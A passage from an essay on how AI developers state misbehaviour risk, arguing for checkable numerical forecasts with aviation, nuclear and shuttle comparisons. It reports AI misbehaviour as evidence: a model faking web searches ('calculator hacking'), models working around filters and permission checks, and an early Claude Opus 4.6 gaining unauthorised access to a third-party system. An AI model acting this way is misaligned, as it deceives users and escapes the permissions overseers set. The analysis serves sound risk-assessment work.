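All these rates describe what a developer has already observed. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI also forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the data on real use, although they had changed the method after the model's release. The least accurate forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched. The forecast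 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer for 8 of them.

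The researchers also avoided forecasts of exactly 0 when they compared rates. For K cases in N conversations, they used (K + 1/2)/(N + 1) as the rate, so they used a rate of about 5 in a million for a behaviour that never appeared in 100,000 conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits its method to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. To have a 1% risk of any deletion in a billion tasks, the file assistant would need a failure rate 500,000 times lower than that.

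| Statement | Event | Number | Uses or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rating of September 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | None ("low") | Not stated |
| OpenAI's warning of August 2026 | Astra has Critical cyber capabilities | None ("cannot rule out") | At the time of writing |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 | Working around filters and permission checks | Below 0.01% | Monitored internal use |
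| OpenAI's simulation of Astra | A flag at level 3 or above | 0.063% | 54,218 replayed internal tasks |
| OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | One rate for each | Replies in real use, measured after release |

### One in a billion per flight hour

Guidance from the US and European aviation regulators sorts the possible failures of a large aircraft by their effects and sets a maximum probability for each class.

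| Effect of the failure | Word for the required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 or less |

The limit of 10^-9 came from accident statistics. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally, leaving 10^-9 for each.

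The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If a fleet flies 100 million hours, the probability that a given kind of failure at the limit happens at least once is about 0.095. If all 100 kinds are at the limit, the expected number of failures is 10. The risks would also add up for a developer who called each of 100 harmful behaviours "very low risk", but the developer could not calculate the total without numbers.

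Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10^-9, so regulators do not require software developers to show by measurement that their programs meet it. The standard DO-178C instead assigns each program a level from A to E according to how bad its failure would be. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, which is for programs whose failure could be catastrophic, 26 at level D and none at level E. The objectives include tracing the code to written requirements and showing that the tests exercise it thoroughly.

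An auditor can check whether a developer has met these objectives, but that check does not establish how often the program will fail. Developers of language models would also have difficulty meeting them, because no one can explain which requirement each weight in a trained model serves, as a programmer can for a line of code.

The general standard IEC 61508 uses four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that works continuously, the highest level allows between 10^-9 and 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour. For a function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the highest level allows a probability of dangerous failure between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per demand. For software, the standard mainly recommends development methods for each level. An optional annex explains how to estimate reliability statistically from earlier operation.

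In some industries, developers present their evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a failure rate, a completed list of development steps or both, so a developer asked for one does not necessarily have to give a number.

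### What the rules for AI ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from such models.

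The code accepts qualitative and semi-quantitative estimates as well as quantitative ones. Its examples include a score such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore give a rating of "low", as long as it also estimates how severe the harm would be.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines the event more exactly. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of such risks by the time they release a new model, but the law does not require them to give a probability. In its framework for complying with both sets of rules, OpenAI calls a risk "systemic" if either set covers it.

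### The case for numbers

Words for probability mean different things to different people. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Numerical estimates also let people check later who was right. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the flights were independent, this result is about 260,000 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'.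 If the two groups had written "low" and "very low", it would have been much harder to test either estimate against this record.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. An assessor traces the steps by which a system could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

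*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers should state how much risk is too much and use that limit to choose capability thresholds. But it recommends basing decisions about particular models mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough.

### The case against numbers

Opponents object that stating a number implies more knowledge than the developer has. In 1975, for example, the US Reactor Safety Study put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable.

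Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after it lost coolant and its operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so its list of accident sequences was useful even though its overall risk estimate was not trustworthy. A developer can reduce false precision by giving a range, but people often repeat a number without its range, as they did with the reactor study. Replacing the number with "low" does not make the underlying estimate more accurate.

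A second objection is that a published probability might reflect the developer's prior more than the tests. After the same 10,000 clean tests, the file assistant's developer could reasonably arrive at a probability of 0.0009 or of 0.90 for at least one deletion in deployment, depending on the prior. The developer can publish the prior too, or show the result for several priors. This helps if the results are close together, but if they range from 0.0009 to 0.90, the wide range is the finding, and a word such as "low" would hide it.

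Critics also point out that there is no *reference class*, a group of similar past cases from which to take a frequency. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the ratings describe, and each new model differs from the last. The objection is weak for ordinary misbehaviour, because developers can measure it in earlier models. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that the previous model's rates often predict the next model's rates well.

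For catastrophes, the objection is much stronger. An assessor can divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and measure how often some of them occur, such as a model attacking systems outside its task. But other steps have never happened, and the product of the steps' probabilities is only as reliable as the least certain one. A person can still have a credence for such an event, but it will be hard to test, because a developer who gives a 1% probability of catastrophe this year and one who gives 0.001% will almost certainly observe the same outcome.

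### Claude Opus 4.6 and the incident of January 2026

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system. Anthropic later said that it did not identify the incident until August. It was therefore unaware of the incident when it wrote that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" and named internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as the measures that limited the risk.

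In July the company had already searched for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving other versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in those three to an error in the set-up of an outside company's test environment. While collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a further set of transcripts that the search had missed, one of which contained the January incident.

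The rating concerned the risk of sabotage with serious consequences. A single unauthorised access during a test can happen even if that risk is very low, so the incident did not prove the rating wrong. Anthropic still treated the incidents it knew of in August as evidence and raised its rating to "low".

Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" does not show how strong it thought the evidence was. The incidents multiplied the odds by about 10 if those words meant 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but only by about 2 if they meant 1% and 2%. If the company had instead forecast how many times its models would access outside systems without permission during a year of testing, the January incident would have counted towards the total as soon as somebody found it.

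### The parts of a statement that can be checked

A statement about a model's future behaviour is checkable if two people who disagree about the model can agree on what would prove the statement right or wrong. A checkable statement needs seven parts, shown here for the file assistant.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | A file that existed before the task loses its contents, although the user did not ask for this |
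| Uses covered | All tasks that customers submit through the desktop application |
| Period | The first 30 days after release |
| Conditions | The same weights, tools and safeguards as in the tests |
| Number or range | A probability of 95% that an audit of 100,000 tasks finds at most 30 such losses |
| Evidence | 10,000 tasks drawn at random from a trial with customers, with no loss, and a uniform prior for the failure rate |
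| Scoring | An outside auditor picks the tasks at random, compares the disk before and after each one, reviews every loss and publishes the count |

The action includes emptying or overwriting a file as well as deleting it. The uses covered include those in which someone deliberately tricks the assistant, so a deletion caused this way counts.

The conditions matter because developers change models and safeguards after release. Astra acted very differently in OpenAI's hacking tests than in the UK institute's, and the Claude incidents happened in test environments with unintended internet access. If a condition is not met, the developer should say so and still report what happened. Otherwise it could excuse any failure by pointing to some small change.

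The number in the table follows from the evidence. By the rule of succession, the developer expects about ten losses in 100,000 tasks. Because the rate itself is uncertain, the actual count could be quite different. The probability of more than 30 losses is

(100,000 / 110,000)^31 ≈ 0.05,

which leaves 95% for 30 or fewer.

A colleague who thinks the failure rate is one in a million expects 0.1 losses and can give the same event a probability of almost 1, while a critic who thinks the rate is one in a thousand expects 100 losses and can give it a probability close to 0. All three have different priors, but they can agree in advance on the audit and a proper scoring rule. If the auditor finds 85 losses, the critic gets the best score and the colleague has to explain the result.

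The auditor needs access to real tasks, which are private, but outsiders can sometimes use public data instead. OpenAI's researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older models. These forecasts differed from the rates in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. Because WildChat consists of chats, an auditor of the file assistant would also need a way to reproduce users' files.

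The developer should settle all seven parts before release and publish the result even if it is embarrassing. If a company makes 20 well-founded forecasts, each with a probability of 95%, one should fail on average. Reporting only the successes would make the company's forecasts look more reliable than they are.
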